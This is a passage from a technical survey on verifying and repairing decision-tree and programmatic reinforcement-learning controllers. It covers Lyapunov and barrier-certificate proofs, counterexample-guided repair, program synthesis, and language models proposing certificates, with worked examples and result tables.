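where (P⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the inverse of P. In the example this is 0.25/0.8 = 0.3125. The safe choice is the smallest of these values over all tests on the path to the leaf, or the ρ from the sum-of-squares program if that is smaller still. Bastani and colleagues suggested training the tree to branch further from zero, and this helps here too, because doubling c makes the limit on ρ four times as large.

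The corrected region can leave out many starting states from which the policy succeeds. A cart that starts at rest at x = −2 has V = 6, but it overshoots zero only as far as x = 0.33, so it stays out of the second leaf and comes to rest as intended.

The region reported for the cart and pole may still be correct. The original proof applies to the tree if the level set V ≤ 3.75 lies entirely on one side of the tree's single test, which depends on the test's threshold.

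### Proofs that cover several leaves

A proof confined to one leaf says nothing about the rest of the tree. One way to go further, which Bastani and colleagues mention, is to patch several regions of attraction together. Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues (2009), in *LQR-Trees*, combined many local linear controllers, each with its own sum-of-squares proof, into one policy whose stable region gradually covers the states from which the goal can be reached. (These "trees" are trees of motion plans, not decision trees.)

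Another way is to find a single V that decreases in every leaf, as x² did for the three-leaf version of the small example. That proof covered all states with |x| < 1, while the middle leaf alone would have given only |x| ≤ 0.5. In continuous time, the controller may switch back and forth rapidly at a boundary, so that the state moves along the boundary at some average of the two leaves' velocities. If V is smooth and decreases under both leaves' formulas there, it also decreases under any average of them. Zhou and colleagues warn that this reasoning does not hold for a V with kinks when the controller jumps.

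*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) automates the search for V when the system follows a different linear formula in each of several regions. A learner proposes a function that fits sampled states. A verifier solves an optimisation problem to look for a state where the function fails, and the learner adds any such state to its samples. The procedure is guaranteed to stop, either with a valid function or with a proof that none exists among the candidates. The method was built for neural controllers, but a tree with linear leaves on a linear system also produces a closed loop that is linear in each region.

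Ren, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees*, proved a weaker kind of stability for trees with diagonal tests and linear leaves. Their trees imitate model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. The cost of the best plan serves as the Lyapunov function. If the tree's action differs slightly from the planner's, this cost still falls far from zero but may not fall close to it, so runs are only guaranteed to end near zero. How near depends on the largest error e, which Ren and colleagues bound by

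e ≤ δ + J + (K₁ + K₂)√n · h/2

Here δ is the largest error on the training states, which form a grid with spacing h in n dimensions. J is the largest jump between neighbouring leaves, and K₁ and K₂ measure how steeply the tree's and the planner's actions change. The bound includes only one jump, so it can fail if several leaf boundaries lie between a state and the nearest grid point.

In a problem with two state variables, a tree of depth two matched the planner almost exactly, but that system would return to zero even without a controller. In a problem with four variables, the planner's exact policy has 58,227 linear pieces. A tree of depth eight, which has at most 256 leaves, performed only 0.46% worse. The experiments measured root-mean-square error, but the theorem's condition is a bound on the largest error, so the results do not establish that either tree meets it.

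Decision trees have lost some of their advantage in stability proofs since 2018, when Bastani and colleagues knew of no method for neural networks except enumeration. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) lists several later methods, which use SMT solvers, optimisation with integer variables or the network verifier α,β-CROWN. According to *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), sum-of-squares methods are often limited to linear or polynomial controllers, and neural controllers show promise for more complicated systems and larger regions of attraction. A candidate Lyapunov function can come from any source, because it is checked separately from the search. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose the functions, and an SMT solver or the proof checker Lean tests them against a fixed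 policy.

The Lyapunov function V can itself be a ReLU network. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) divides the state space into regions where the network is linear, so checking the corners of each region is enough to show that V is positive. The gradient of V is constant within each region, so the only nonlinearity in V̇ comes from the system itself, and the proof can use the true equations instead of a polynomial approximation. For the system above that has no polynomial Lyapunov function, an early candidate with eight neurons produced 16 regions and failed in ten of them. The failures became training data for the next candidate.

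Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking such a function is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their method assumes that the closed loop's equations are continuously differentiable, which is not true for a tree whose action jumps from one leaf to the next.

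## Repairing a tree that fails its check

When a verifier finds a tree unsafe, repairing it is often better than training and verifying new trees until one passes, which may take many attempts. Bastani and colleagues repaired a tree by hand for toy Pong and listed automatic repair as future work. Later methods check whether the failure is real, look for the decision that caused it, change the policy and run the verifier again.

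This loop may never end, because fixing one failure can create another. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) notes that when a verifier finds the failures, the policy is safe if the loop ends.

### Is the failure real?

A verifier may raise a false alarm because over-approximation added states that the system cannot actually reach. The simplest test is to simulate runs from the part of the starting set that led to the alarm, since a single failing run proves that the alarm is real. König and colleagues did this for six trees that control the mountain car. They divided the starting positions into 1,024 intervals per tree, and in 2,737 of these intervals the verifier could not prove that the car always reaches the goal in time. They simulated 1,024 runs from each of those 2,737 intervals, and in 98.6% of the intervals at least one run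 missed the goal, so at most 39 of the alarms were false.

If no simulated run fails, the failure may still be real but rare. A more precise analysis, such as one with smaller starting sets, can help. The verifier in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) saves memory by merging boxes of states that receive the same action. A merged box can contain states that the system never reaches, so after an alarm the verifier repeats the last step without merging. If the alarm disappears, merging caused it, and the verifier stops merging at that point from then on.

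A policy can also be repaired without knowing whether the failure was real. Kresse and colleagues trained a controller to steer a car past two obstacles. It had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier reported a possible failure at the third step. Their repair method took 42 seconds and changed the action in 39 small boxes of the state space, after which the controller passed verification. The simulated runs had almost never entered some of these boxes, so the report may have come from rare failures or from over-approximation. The proof for the repaired controller is valid in both cases. If the report was a false alarm, the only drawback is an unnecessary change in behaviour.

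### Finding the decision that caused it

A repair often has to change an earlier action, not the last one before the failure. For example, a car that is already going too fast will hit an obstacle even if it brakes fully.

The system x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u shows the same effect. Suppose a state is unsafe if |x| is above 2, and the two-leaf tree has the wrong threshold, so it outputs −1 if x is above 0.9 and +1 otherwise. A run from x = 0.85 goes as follows.

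| Step | x | Action u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.850 | +1 |
| 1 | 1.035 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.039 | −1 |
| 27 | 1.417 | −1 |
| 36 | 1.984 | −1 |
| 37 | 2.082 | (unsafe) |

From step 1 onwards, the tree applies the maximum push towards zero. But above x = 1 the growth is stronger than that push, so no action can prevent the failure. The only wrong decision was at step 0, 37 steps before the failure.

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, call such a decision a fault. It can lead from a state where some policy could still guarantee safety to a state where no policy can. In the example, the action +1 is a fault when 0.818 < x ≤ 0.9, because the next state is above 1.

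Jain and colleagues find faults by working backwards along a failing run and checking at each state whether any policy could still avoid the failure. This check can be slow. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) proved that the most effective earlier algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Their own algorithm takes polynomial time and is about as fast on the problems that the earlier one handled well. It starts from the existing policy and changes it as little as possible, which is efficient because a similar safe policy often exists.

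### Retraining from the failures

VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, repairs a single decision tree by retraining it on its failures. Each round has four steps:

1. **Verify.** The verifier follows sets of states (boxes or zonotopes) through the tree and the environment, and records the actions that led to each set. If it finds no violation within the horizon, the tree is safe and the loop ends.
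2. **Trace back.** The verifier takes the part of each violating set that violates the property and undoes the recorded actions one at a time, starting with the latest. In the one-variable system, undoing an action means computing x = (x′ − 0.1u)/1.1.
3. **Retrain.** The tree gets another 100,000 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. Half of the training runs start in the regions found by tracing back, and each region is equally likely whatever its size. The other half start in the usual places, so that the tree does not forget what it has learned.
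4. **Accept or reject.** The verifier checks the new tree. For the cart and pole, the new tree replaces the old one if the verifier can prove at least as many steps. For the mountain car, it must prove safety for a larger share of the starting positions. Otherwise König and colleagues discard the new tree and retrain the old one with a different random seed.

VESPA goes back a fixed number of steps from the failure and does not check whether the failure is still avoidable there. In the one-variable example, going back ten steps leads to x = 1.417, where no amount of training can prevent the failure. For the cart and pole, König and colleagues tried 2, 6, 10 and 14 steps on a separate set of trees and chose 10. For the mountain car, they went back all 200 steps to the start, because any earlier action may cause the car to miss the goal.

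**Cart and pole.** The property was that the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 metres of the centre for 200 steps. König and colleagues repaired 24 trees of depth seven, twice each, with up to 11 rounds of retraining. They compared VESPA with an otherwise identical loop in which every training run started in the usual places. The table gives averages over 48 runs of each loop. The maximum total reward, or return, is 500.

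| Rounds | Steps proved, VESPA | Steps proved, usual starts | Return, VESPA | Return, usual starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 496 | 496 |
| 2 | 85.1 | 74.5 | 445 | 473 |
| 5 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 429 | 468 |
| 11 | 92.7 | 85.2 | 423 | 477 |

VESPA got as far in two rounds as the other loop did in ten, but neither loop proved all 200 steps safe. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of VESPA's 48 runs and in 26 of the other loop's runs. The true number of safe steps in those runs may be higher than the table shows, which makes the final results hard to compare. VESPA was ahead in 14 of the 48 pairs and behind in 2, and the remaining 32 were equal or impossible to rank.

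König and colleagues also excluded from the averages any tree for which the verifier ran out of memory before finding a violation, since there was no failure to learn from.

The verifier nevertheless got about nine times as far as the earlier ten-step proofs. (Schilling and colleagues' proof for unlimited time covered a tree of only five nodes and put no limit on where the cart goes.)

The repaired trees' average return fell from 496 to 423, but the median was still 492, so a minority of trees must have lost a lot. König and colleagues suggest that this is because the training runs ended after 200 steps, while the return is measured over 500. However, the other loop also stopped its training runs at 200 steps, and its return fell only to 477, so the focus on failures probably played a part too. The loop doesn't consider return when it accepts a new tree, so nothing in it prevents such losses.

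The results were much better on mountain car, where the car had to reach the goal within 200 steps from every standard starting position. At first, the verifier could prove this for an average of 55.7% of the starting range. After at most five rounds, it could prove it for the whole range in 53 of 60 runs with VESPA, compared with 46 of 60 with the loop that used the usual starts. The average return rose from 84 to 92 for both.

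Most of the improvement therefore came from retraining and verifying repeatedly, which both loops did. Both loops succeeded in 42 pairs, in which VESPA needed an average of 2.2 rounds and the other loop 2.7. VESPA alone succeeded in 11 pairs, and the other loop alone in 4. If neither were better, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. So the evidence that retraining from failures helps is fairly weak for the mountain car, and stronger for the early rounds on the cart and pole.

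### Why a high return does not show safety

Measuring the return of a repaired tree takes much less computation than verifying it. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify a tree step by step and judge each edit by running the new version to see how much reward it earns. These runs can show that an edit preserves performance, but a tree with an excellent return can still be unsafe.

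König and colleagues tested this on the cart and pole, where the return should reflect safety as closely as it can, because the policy earns a point for every step until it enters an unsafe state. They trained 21 trees with VIPER and 32 policies with SYMPOL, which trains trees directly by reinforcement learning. From each group they picked three with an average return of at least 490. All six passed a ten-step check like that of Bastani and colleagues, but the verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one of them safe for only 27.

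Some of these verdicts might be due to over-approximation or lack of memory, but two of the six trees definitely fail. One is the tree with only 12 failures in 100 million sampled starts. Each failing run loses at most 500 points, so together these failures lower the average return by at most

12 × 500 / 100,000,000 = 0.00006 points

No practical test could detect such a small difference. Training is also unlikely to remove the failures, because they barely affect the average return it maximises and would rarely occur by chance. VESPA makes them common during training by starting half of the runs near them.

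### Changing single decisions

Retraining can alter any part of a tree. Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, in *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, instead change only the leaves involved in a fault. Their policies are ensembles of 20 trees, whose leaves hold the scores for each action. They repair an ensemble as follows:

1. **Fuzzing** searches for failing runs by simulation. Where an action has several possible outcomes, it favours those that bring the system closer to an unsafe state.
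2. **Fault analysis** finds the faults on these runs.
3. **Repair** changes the leaf scores by the smallest total amount that makes the policy choose a different action in every faulty state found so far.
4. **Verification** starts once fuzzing finds no new faults. If the verifier finds another failing run, the loop continues with that run.

Suppose an ensemble has two trees, and in a faulty state their leaves give "left" the scores 0.6 and 0.3 and "right" the scores 0.5 and 0.2, so "left" wins by 0.9 to 0.7. Raising the score for "right" in one leaf by slightly more than 0.2 reverses the decision. Every other state that reaches this leaf also gets the higher score for "right", so the policy may change its decision there too. The edit repairs those states as well if they have the same fault, but it may do harm if they don't.

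To see how much this spreading matters, Cascioli and colleagues compared changing leaf scores with adding narrow patches, which are extra trees that each penalise the bad action only in the exact faulty state. Each table cell gives the value before the repair, after changing leaf scores, and after adding narrow patches for the same faults. A start is unsafe if the policy can reach an unsafe state from it.

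| Problem | Faults | Unsafe starts | Runs that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, version CI | 1 | 1.1% / 0% / 0% | 92.0% / 77.7% / 92.8% |
| Blocksworld, version CA | 15 | 1.3% / 0% / 0.9% | 91.8% / 37.3% / 92.7% |
| Airbus logistics-5 | 2,574 | 100% / 0% / 100% | 69.4% / 100% / 88.3% |
| Truck on an icy road | 989 | 100% / 0% / 99.2% | 17.2% / 13.8% / 17.2% |
| Bouncing ball | 531 | 4.9% / 0% / 4.9% | 95.1% / 100% / 95.1% |

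Changing leaf scores usually worked much better. Narrow patches for 2,574 faults made no difference to the share of unsafe starts in the Airbus problem. For the bouncing ball, whose position and speed are real numbers, the exact faulty state almost never comes up again. (The comparison is a little unfair to narrow patches, because the faults came from the loop that changed leaf scores, and the patched policy may have had others.)

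Repairing a tree can make it reach the goal less often. In Blocksworld, correcting a single fault lowered the share of runs that reach the goal from 92.0% to 77.7%, because the policy began to cycle through the same states. A narrow patch for the same fault removed the danger without lowering that share.

Cascioli and colleagues proved that, with unlimited time and memory, the loop always ends with a safe policy on any finite problem that has one. In practice, they obtained a proof for 9 of 47 test problems. In most of the others, the verifier ran out of time or memory, so 0% in the table does not necessarily mean that the policy was proved safe. Fuzzing alone usually found the faults that mattered, but in two icy-road problems it left 29% and 46% of the starts unsafe. Reducing these figures to zero required the failing runs that the verifier found.

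### How far should an edit reach?

In a single tree, an engineer can choose exactly which states an edit affects. The faulty two-leaf tree, which outputs +1 at x = 0.85 when it should output −1, allows at least three edits:

- **Change the leaf's action to −1.** This corrects the decision at 0.85, but the leaf also covers all negative states. From x = −0.95, where +1 was right, the state now moves to −1.145 and can never recover.
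- **Change the action only at x = 0.85.** A run from 0.86 still moves to 1.046 and fails.
- **Split the leaf at 0.8 and output −1 above it.** This changes only the decisions between 0.8 and 0.9. If runs start in [−0.95, 0.95], they now stay in [−0.95, 0.98] forever, so the tree is safe.

Placing the split correctly requires knowing which states the system cannot recover from. The largest x at which the tree may output +1 is 0.818, because the next state is then exactly 1.

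People can make such edits by hand if the tree is small enough to read. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) edited distilled trees to correct unwanted behaviour in Atari games, but they did not prove anything about the edited trees.

Kresse and colleagues automated the search for local edits. They tested it on small logic circuits instead of trees, but these circuits also take a single action throughout each box of states. When the verifier finds a failing box, the method looks for another action that keeps every state in the box safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for an action there, checking one step further ahead. Looking one step ahead was usually enough for the car with two obstacles, but some cruise-control repairs required looking 11 or more steps ahead.

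The repairs can conflict, because two failures may call for different actions in the same box. A solver therefore looks for one set of actions that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. If none exists, the method goes further back. After every change, the verifier repeats its analysis from the earliest step that the change could affect. Even a tiny edit requires this, because a new action can send runs into parts of the state space that they never visited before.

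In the cruise-control task, this method repaired all five controllers and proved that they never hit the car in front. It changed the action in about 8% of the boxes, while retraining the same controllers on their failures changed about 97%. Both methods were given in advance the states from which a collision is unavoidable. The repair also raised the average return from 2,434 to 3,861, so making a controller safe doesn't have to reduce its performance.

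Local edits can make a tree much larger. To isolate one box, a tree may need two extra tests for every state variable. One of the docking controllers that Kresse and colleagues repaired needed changes in 3,309 boxes, and a tree with that many edits would be too large to read.

A local edit that passes the safety check can still ruin the policy's performance. Cascioli and colleagues proved nine policies safe, including the Blocksworld policy that reached its goal in only 77.7% of runs after one correction. A policy can loop forever without entering an unsafe state, so verification detects this failure only if the property also requires the policy to reach the goal.

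## Searching for a program and its proof together

Repair methods start from a finished policy and depend on some nearby policy having a proof. Another approach is to search for a program and its safety proof at the same time. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) does this with counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. One procedure proposes a candidate, a second tries to verify it, and any case the second cannot verify guides the next proposal.

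The user supplies a trained network and two templates. The first template gives the form of the program, for example

u = θ₁s₁ + … + θₙsₙ + θₙ₊₁

for n state variables, with the numbers θ left open. The second gives the form of the proof, which is a polynomial with open coefficients and a limit on its degree. The user doesn't have to write any if-statements, because the method adds them when one formula is not enough.

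### Fitting the program

A random search chooses θ so that the program imitates the network:

1. Set every θ to 0.
2. Pick a random direction δ. Run the program with θ moved a small distance ν along δ, and again with θ moved the same distance the other way.
3. Score both sets of runs. Each visited state costs the distance between the program's action and the network's, and an unsafe state costs a large fixed penalty instead.
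4. Move θ towards the better score and repeat from step 2 until θ settles.

With d₊ and d₋ for the two scores and α for the learning rate, step 4 is

θ ← θ + α · (d₊ − d₋)/ν · δ

As in DAgger, the states come from the student's own runs. The penalty steers the search away from dangerous programs, but it doesn't prove that the resulting program is safe, because the runs are only samples.

One test system was a pendulum balanced upright, with angle η and angular velocity ω. The angle starts within 20 degrees of zero and the velocity within 20 degrees per second of zero, and a state is unsafe if either exceeds 90 in magnitude. The search returned the controller u = −12.05η − 5.87ω. If the pendulum is leaning and moving right, the controller pushes it hard to the left.

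### Barrier certificates

To prove such a program safe, Zhu and colleagues look for a barrier certificate. Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, proposed this kind of proof in 2004. It is a function E of the state that meets three conditions:

- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′.

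The set of states with E(s) ≤ 0 is then an inductive invariant. It contains the starting states by the second condition and no unsafe ones by the first. If E(s) ≤ 0, the third condition gives E(s′) ≤ E(s) ≤ 0, so no run can leave the set. (A Lyapunov function has to fall along every run, while a barrier certificate only has to avoid rising.)

For example, suppose the system x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u has the controller u = −2x, so x′ = 0.9x. Runs start in [−0.95, 0.95], and a state is unsafe if |x| is above 1. We can use E(x) = x² − 0.95, which is above 0.05 at every unsafe state and at most −0.0475 at every starting state. Each step multiplies x² by 0.81, so E never rises. This proves safety for unlimited time without computing sets of reachable states, an advantage that *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* emphasises.

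The third condition is stronger than safety requires. If the two-leaf tree replaces the formula, x = 0.01 leads to x = −0.089. Both states are far from the unsafe region, but x² rises from 0.0001 to 0.0079, so E(x) = x² − 0.95 is no longer a certificate. An inductive invariant would only require that no run cross from E ≤ 0 to E > 0.

Zhu and colleagues use the stricter condition because it makes the search efficient. If two polynomials satisfy all three conditions, so does any weighted average of them, so the valid coefficients form a convex set. The weaker condition does not guarantee this. Zhu and colleagues write each condition as a sum-of-squares constraint, much as in the stability proofs, and use the convex solver Mosek to search for coefficients that satisfy all of them. The conditions can also allow for a disturbance with known limits, such as road curvature, if the third condition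 holds for every disturbance within those limits.

### Adding a branch when one formula is not enough

One formula may not have a certificate that covers every starting state. An outer loop then divides up the starting states:

1. Pick a starting state s₀ that no certificate covers yet. At first, any starting state will do.
2. Fit a program for the starting states in a box around s₀. The first box is large enough to contain all of them.
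3. Look for a barrier certificate for this program and these starts.
4. If the solver finds none, halve the size of the box and go back to step 2.
5. If it finds one, store the program P and its invariant φ, which is the set where E ≤ 0. The SMT solver Z3 then checks whether the stored invariants together contain every starting state. If they don't, go back to step 1.

The stored pairs become the branches of the final program:

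> if the state is in φ₁, use P₁; otherwise, if it is in φ₂, use P₂; and so on

This program is safe because the union of the invariants is an inductive invariant of the whole program. If the state is in φ₁, the program uses P₁, which keeps the next state in φ₁. If the state is in φ₂ but not in φ₁, the program uses P₂, which keeps the next state in φ₂. If that next state is also in φ₁, P₁ takes over, which is safe because the certificate for P₁ applies to every state in φ₁, however the run got there.

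Zhu and colleagues use the invariants themselves as the tests, so runs don't leave the leaf region where the proof applies. The tests are hard to read, however. In one program for the pendulum, each formula has two terms, but each test is a degree-four polynomial with coefficients as large as 115,496.

### The Duffing oscillator

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the loop with the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. With position x, velocity y and control action u, its equations are

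ẋ = y, ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + u

Runs start anywhere with |x| ≤ 2.5 and |y| ≤ 2. A state is unsafe if |x| or |y| is above 5.

The loop first picked the starting state (−0.46, −0.36). It had to shrink the box of starting states before it found a program with a certificate:

P₁ = 0.39x − 1.41y

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680

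This invariant reaches well beyond the box, but it does not cover all starting states. Z3 returned (2.249, 2), where E₁ is about 1,129. The loop continued from there and found a second pair:

P₂ = 0.88x − 2.34y

E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619

At (2.249, 2), E₂ is about −164, so the second invariant covers this state. The corners of the starting region show how each invariant covers part of the region.

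| Starting state (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ | Program used |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.5, −2) | −1 | 213 | P₁ |
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | 105 | P₁ |
| (2.5, −2) | 561 | −105 | P₂ |
| (2.5, 2) | 1,678 | −7 | P₂ |

The first invariant covers the two corners on the left, and the second covers the two on the right. The printed coefficients are rounded, so the values −1 and −7 are uncertain by a few units. Checking the corners does not show that every starting state is covered, so Z3 checked the entire region. Once it confirmed that the two invariants cover the region, the loop ended with a program of two branches.

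### When the search fails

The loop may never end, because the box around a starting state can keep shrinking without the solver finding a certificate, and there is no limit on how many uncovered states may turn up. Zhu and colleagues suggest that if no program passes even for a tiny box, the network itself may fail from there or the program template may be too simple.

A program without a certificate may still be safe. The two-leaf tree keeps every run that starts in [−0.95, 0.95] safe forever, yet no polynomial of any degree satisfies the three conditions for it. From any x above 1, which is already unsafe, the tree lets x grow without limit. E must stay positive and never rise along such a run, and only a constant polynomial can do this. But a constant cannot be positive at the unsafe states and zero or negative at the starting ones.

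A certificate that the solver finds applies only to the environment model. Zhu and colleagues advance their differential equations in steps of 0.01 seconds with Euler's method, which assumes that the rate of change stays constant during each step. For the pendulum, they also replace the non-polynomial terms with Taylor approximations. The proof covers unlimited time, but only for this approximate system and only at the end of each step.

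### Program sizes, times and degrees

The method produced a proven program for all 15 systems in the main experiments, with certificates of degree four. The table gives some of the results. The times include both fitting and verification.

| System | State variables | Branches | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car suspension | 4 | 1 | 41 s |
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 67 s |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 185 s |
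| Four-car platoon | 8 | 4 | 609 s |
| Oscillator with a filter (not the Duffing oscillator) | 18 | 1 | 618 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 4 | 998 s |
| Pendulum, at most 23 degrees from upright | 2 | 3 | 1,107 s |
| Eight-car platoon | 16 | 1 | 1,217 s |

Eleven of the 15 programs are a single linear formula. The number of branches seems to depend less on the number of variables than on how much room for error the safety property leaves. The pendulum needed one formula when it was allowed to swing to 90 degrees, but three when the limit was 23 degrees.

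The program for the cart and pole keeps the pole within 30 degrees of upright and the cart within 0.3 metres of the centre. The proof by Schilling and colleagues used the true equations but covered only the pole.

On all 15 systems, the programs alone took longer to bring the system to rest than the networks guarded by those programs. The self-driving car needed 514 steps with the program alone, compared with 146 with the guarded network, and the cart and pole needed 1,913 steps, compared with 681.

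The user has to choose the degree of the certificate. A low degree may not allow a suitable shape; for example, a certificate of degree two in two variables can only enclose an ellipse. A high degree allows more shapes but adds many coefficients. A certificate of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients. The next table gives verification times, with the number of coefficients in brackets.

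| System | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | none found in 2 hours (6) | 22.6 s (15) | 23.6 s (45) |
| Self-driving car | none found in 2 hours (15) | 24 s (70) | 25.1 s (495) |
| Eight-car platoon | 172.9 s (153) | 540.2 s (4,845) | none found in 2 hours (735,471) |

Raising the degree from four to eight took almost no extra computation for the two smaller systems but was infeasible for the platoon, which has 16 variables. This limits the method to systems with few variables or simple invariants.

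### Why use a network as a guide?

Training a linear formula directly can be harder than finding one with a trained network as a guide. Zhu and colleagues tried direct training on a pendulum whose control action had to stay between −1 and 1. Neither policy gradients, a standard kind of reinforcement learning, nor random search found a safe formula, despite many attempts to tune the learning rates and rewards. With a trained network as a guide, they quickly found a formula that met the restriction. They attribute the difference to these algorithms working much better on networks, which can then be used to guide the search for a program.

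The network can also remain useful when the environment changes. After Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole on the cart by 0.15 metres, they synthesised a new program from the old network in 239 seconds, whereas networks of that size took at least 1,500 seconds to train.

Failure on one task is weak evidence that a guide is necessary. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, later trained programs without a guiding network to imitate.

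### Training a program against its verifier

Marvel, the method in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification*, uses a verifier during training and adjusts the program to reduce the worst safety violation that the verifier cannot rule out. *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) describes a tool called VEL in almost the same terms and explains it in full.

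A verifier based on reachable sets can fail to prove a program safe because of a real failure, a state added by over-approximation, or a violation between two control steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning can detect only the first, because it samples real states at the control steps. VEL therefore measures the violation on the verifier's own sets. If the property is |x| ≤ 1 and the computed set is [−1.145, 1.145], the loss is 0.145. The loss for a whole run is the largest violation at any step, including any distance by which the final set misses the goal, so a loss of zero proves that the program is safe and reaches the goal.

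VEL starts with a program trained by reinforcement learning and adjusts its parameters to reduce the loss. The verifier, Flow\*, does not provide a gradient, so VEL shifts the parameters slightly in random directions, verifies each version and compares the losses. Each update therefore takes several verifications, so the method is practical only if each verification is fast.

The programs consist of linear tests and linear formulas, like a tree with diagonal tests. To avoid sudden jumps, VEL blends the two branches of each if-statement:

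σ(b) · (first branch) + (1 − σ(b)) · (second branch)

Here b is the value of the tested expression, and σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as b goes from very negative to very positive. The proof is about this blended program, so an engineer who deploys a version with an ordinary if-statement would need a new proof. In one of Wang and Zhu's examples, the blended program outputs 0.48 at the origin, but an ordinary if-statement with the same numbers would output 0.35.

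VEL produced a verified program for each of the 14 test problems. Seven programs passed at the first attempt. The other seven had performed well in simulation but failed verification, and VEL took between 2 and 196 seconds to adjust and prove them. Most of the proofs cover a fixed number of steps. For three systems, Wang and Zhu also showed that every run from a small box returns to it safely, so the same argument applies after each return and the system stays safe indefinitely, as in toy Pong.

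The loop can get stuck at a loss above zero, and then it produces no proof. It also minimises only the violation, so the program's reward can fall.

Wang and Zhu also tried two network verifiers, ReachNN\* and Verisig, on neural controllers for the same tasks. On four of the 14 tasks, neither produced a proof, and most of their successful checks took much longer than VEL's final checks. Verisig was faster on the mountain car, where it needed 52 seconds for the network and VEL needed 233 for the program. Wang and Zhu did not intend to compare the tools, but these results show why they put programs in the training loop.

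### Certificates for other kinds of controller

Most other work that finds a controller and a certificate together does not produce branching programs. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) searches for the parameters of one feedback law and its certificate at the same time. Abate contrasts this with a control certificate, which only proves that a suitable action exists in every state. A controller that uses such a certificate may have to solve an optimisation problem at each step to find that action.

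In *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (2025), the controller chooses among a fixed set of modes, each with its own linear formula for how the system moves. This setup is close to a decision tree with constant actions on a linear system, where each action is a mode.

Neural controllers are often paired with certificates that are also neural networks. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reports that recent methods verify these pairs with the techniques used by the leading network verifiers, but that finding and certifying both together is still difficult. Even checking a given certificate takes extra work when it is a ReLU network. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) points out that such a function has kinks where its derivative is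 undefined, so the usual condition does not apply there.

### Language models that propose certificates

Language models can propose both Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates. In *BarrierBench*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) tested barrier certificate generation on 100 systems, 68 of which also needed a controller. Their method looks up a similar solved problem, then prompts a language model for a certificate and, if needed, a controller. It tests the answer on 5,000 sampled states, and if the answer passes, an SMT solver checks it formally. The method sends any failed conditions and counterexamples back to the model.

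With Claude Sonnet 4, the full method solved 90 of the 100 problems, compared with 41 from a single prompt. With ChatGPT-4o, it solved 46, up from 17. The choice of model therefore mattered about as much as the feedback. The solvers sometimes checked a Taylor approximation of the system, so some of these proofs may not cover the exact equations.

*LLM2Cert* keeps the exact equations and sends conditions that the SMT solvers cannot settle to the proof checker Lean. In one example, the state has two variables and the equations contain a cosine. Runs start within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe states lie within 1 of the point (2, 2). The language model proposed the controller

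u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²)

and a certificate equivalent to E = x₁² + x₂² − 1. SMT solvers proved within 30 seconds each that the controller respects its limits and that E has the right sign on the starting and unsafe states. They could not prove that E falls wherever it equals 0, which is what keeps runs inside the circle. A language model then wrote a proof in Lean. Its first two attempts contained errors, but Lean accepted the third, which shows that E falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

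The full method proved 81 of 105 problems. With only SMT solvers it proved 57, and with only Lean it proved 60. The two checkers are good at different things. When both received the same 81 certificates, the SMT solvers proved all 41 for polynomial systems, in under two seconds on average, but only 18 of the other 40. Lean proved 34 of those 40, taking about ten minutes for each.

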